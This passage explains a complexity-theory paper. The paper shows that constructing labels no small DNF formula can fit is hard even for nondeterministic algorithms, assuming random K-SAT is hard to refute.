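*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* uses hardness of this kind to study a problem that sounds much easier than learning. Given a list of inputs, the task is to label them so that no small DNF formula fits. Random labels almost always work. There are at most 2^15,850 DNF formulas with 100 terms over 100 variables, so random labels for 16,000 inputs fit one of them with probability at most 1 in 2^150. But nobody knows a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that always produces such labels. The paper proves that even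 a nondeterministic one can't, assuming that random K-SAT is hard to refute for algorithms that combine guessing with randomness. This assumption is much stronger than the one behind the hardness of learning DNF formulas, and an efficient algorithm for constructing the labels would disprove it.
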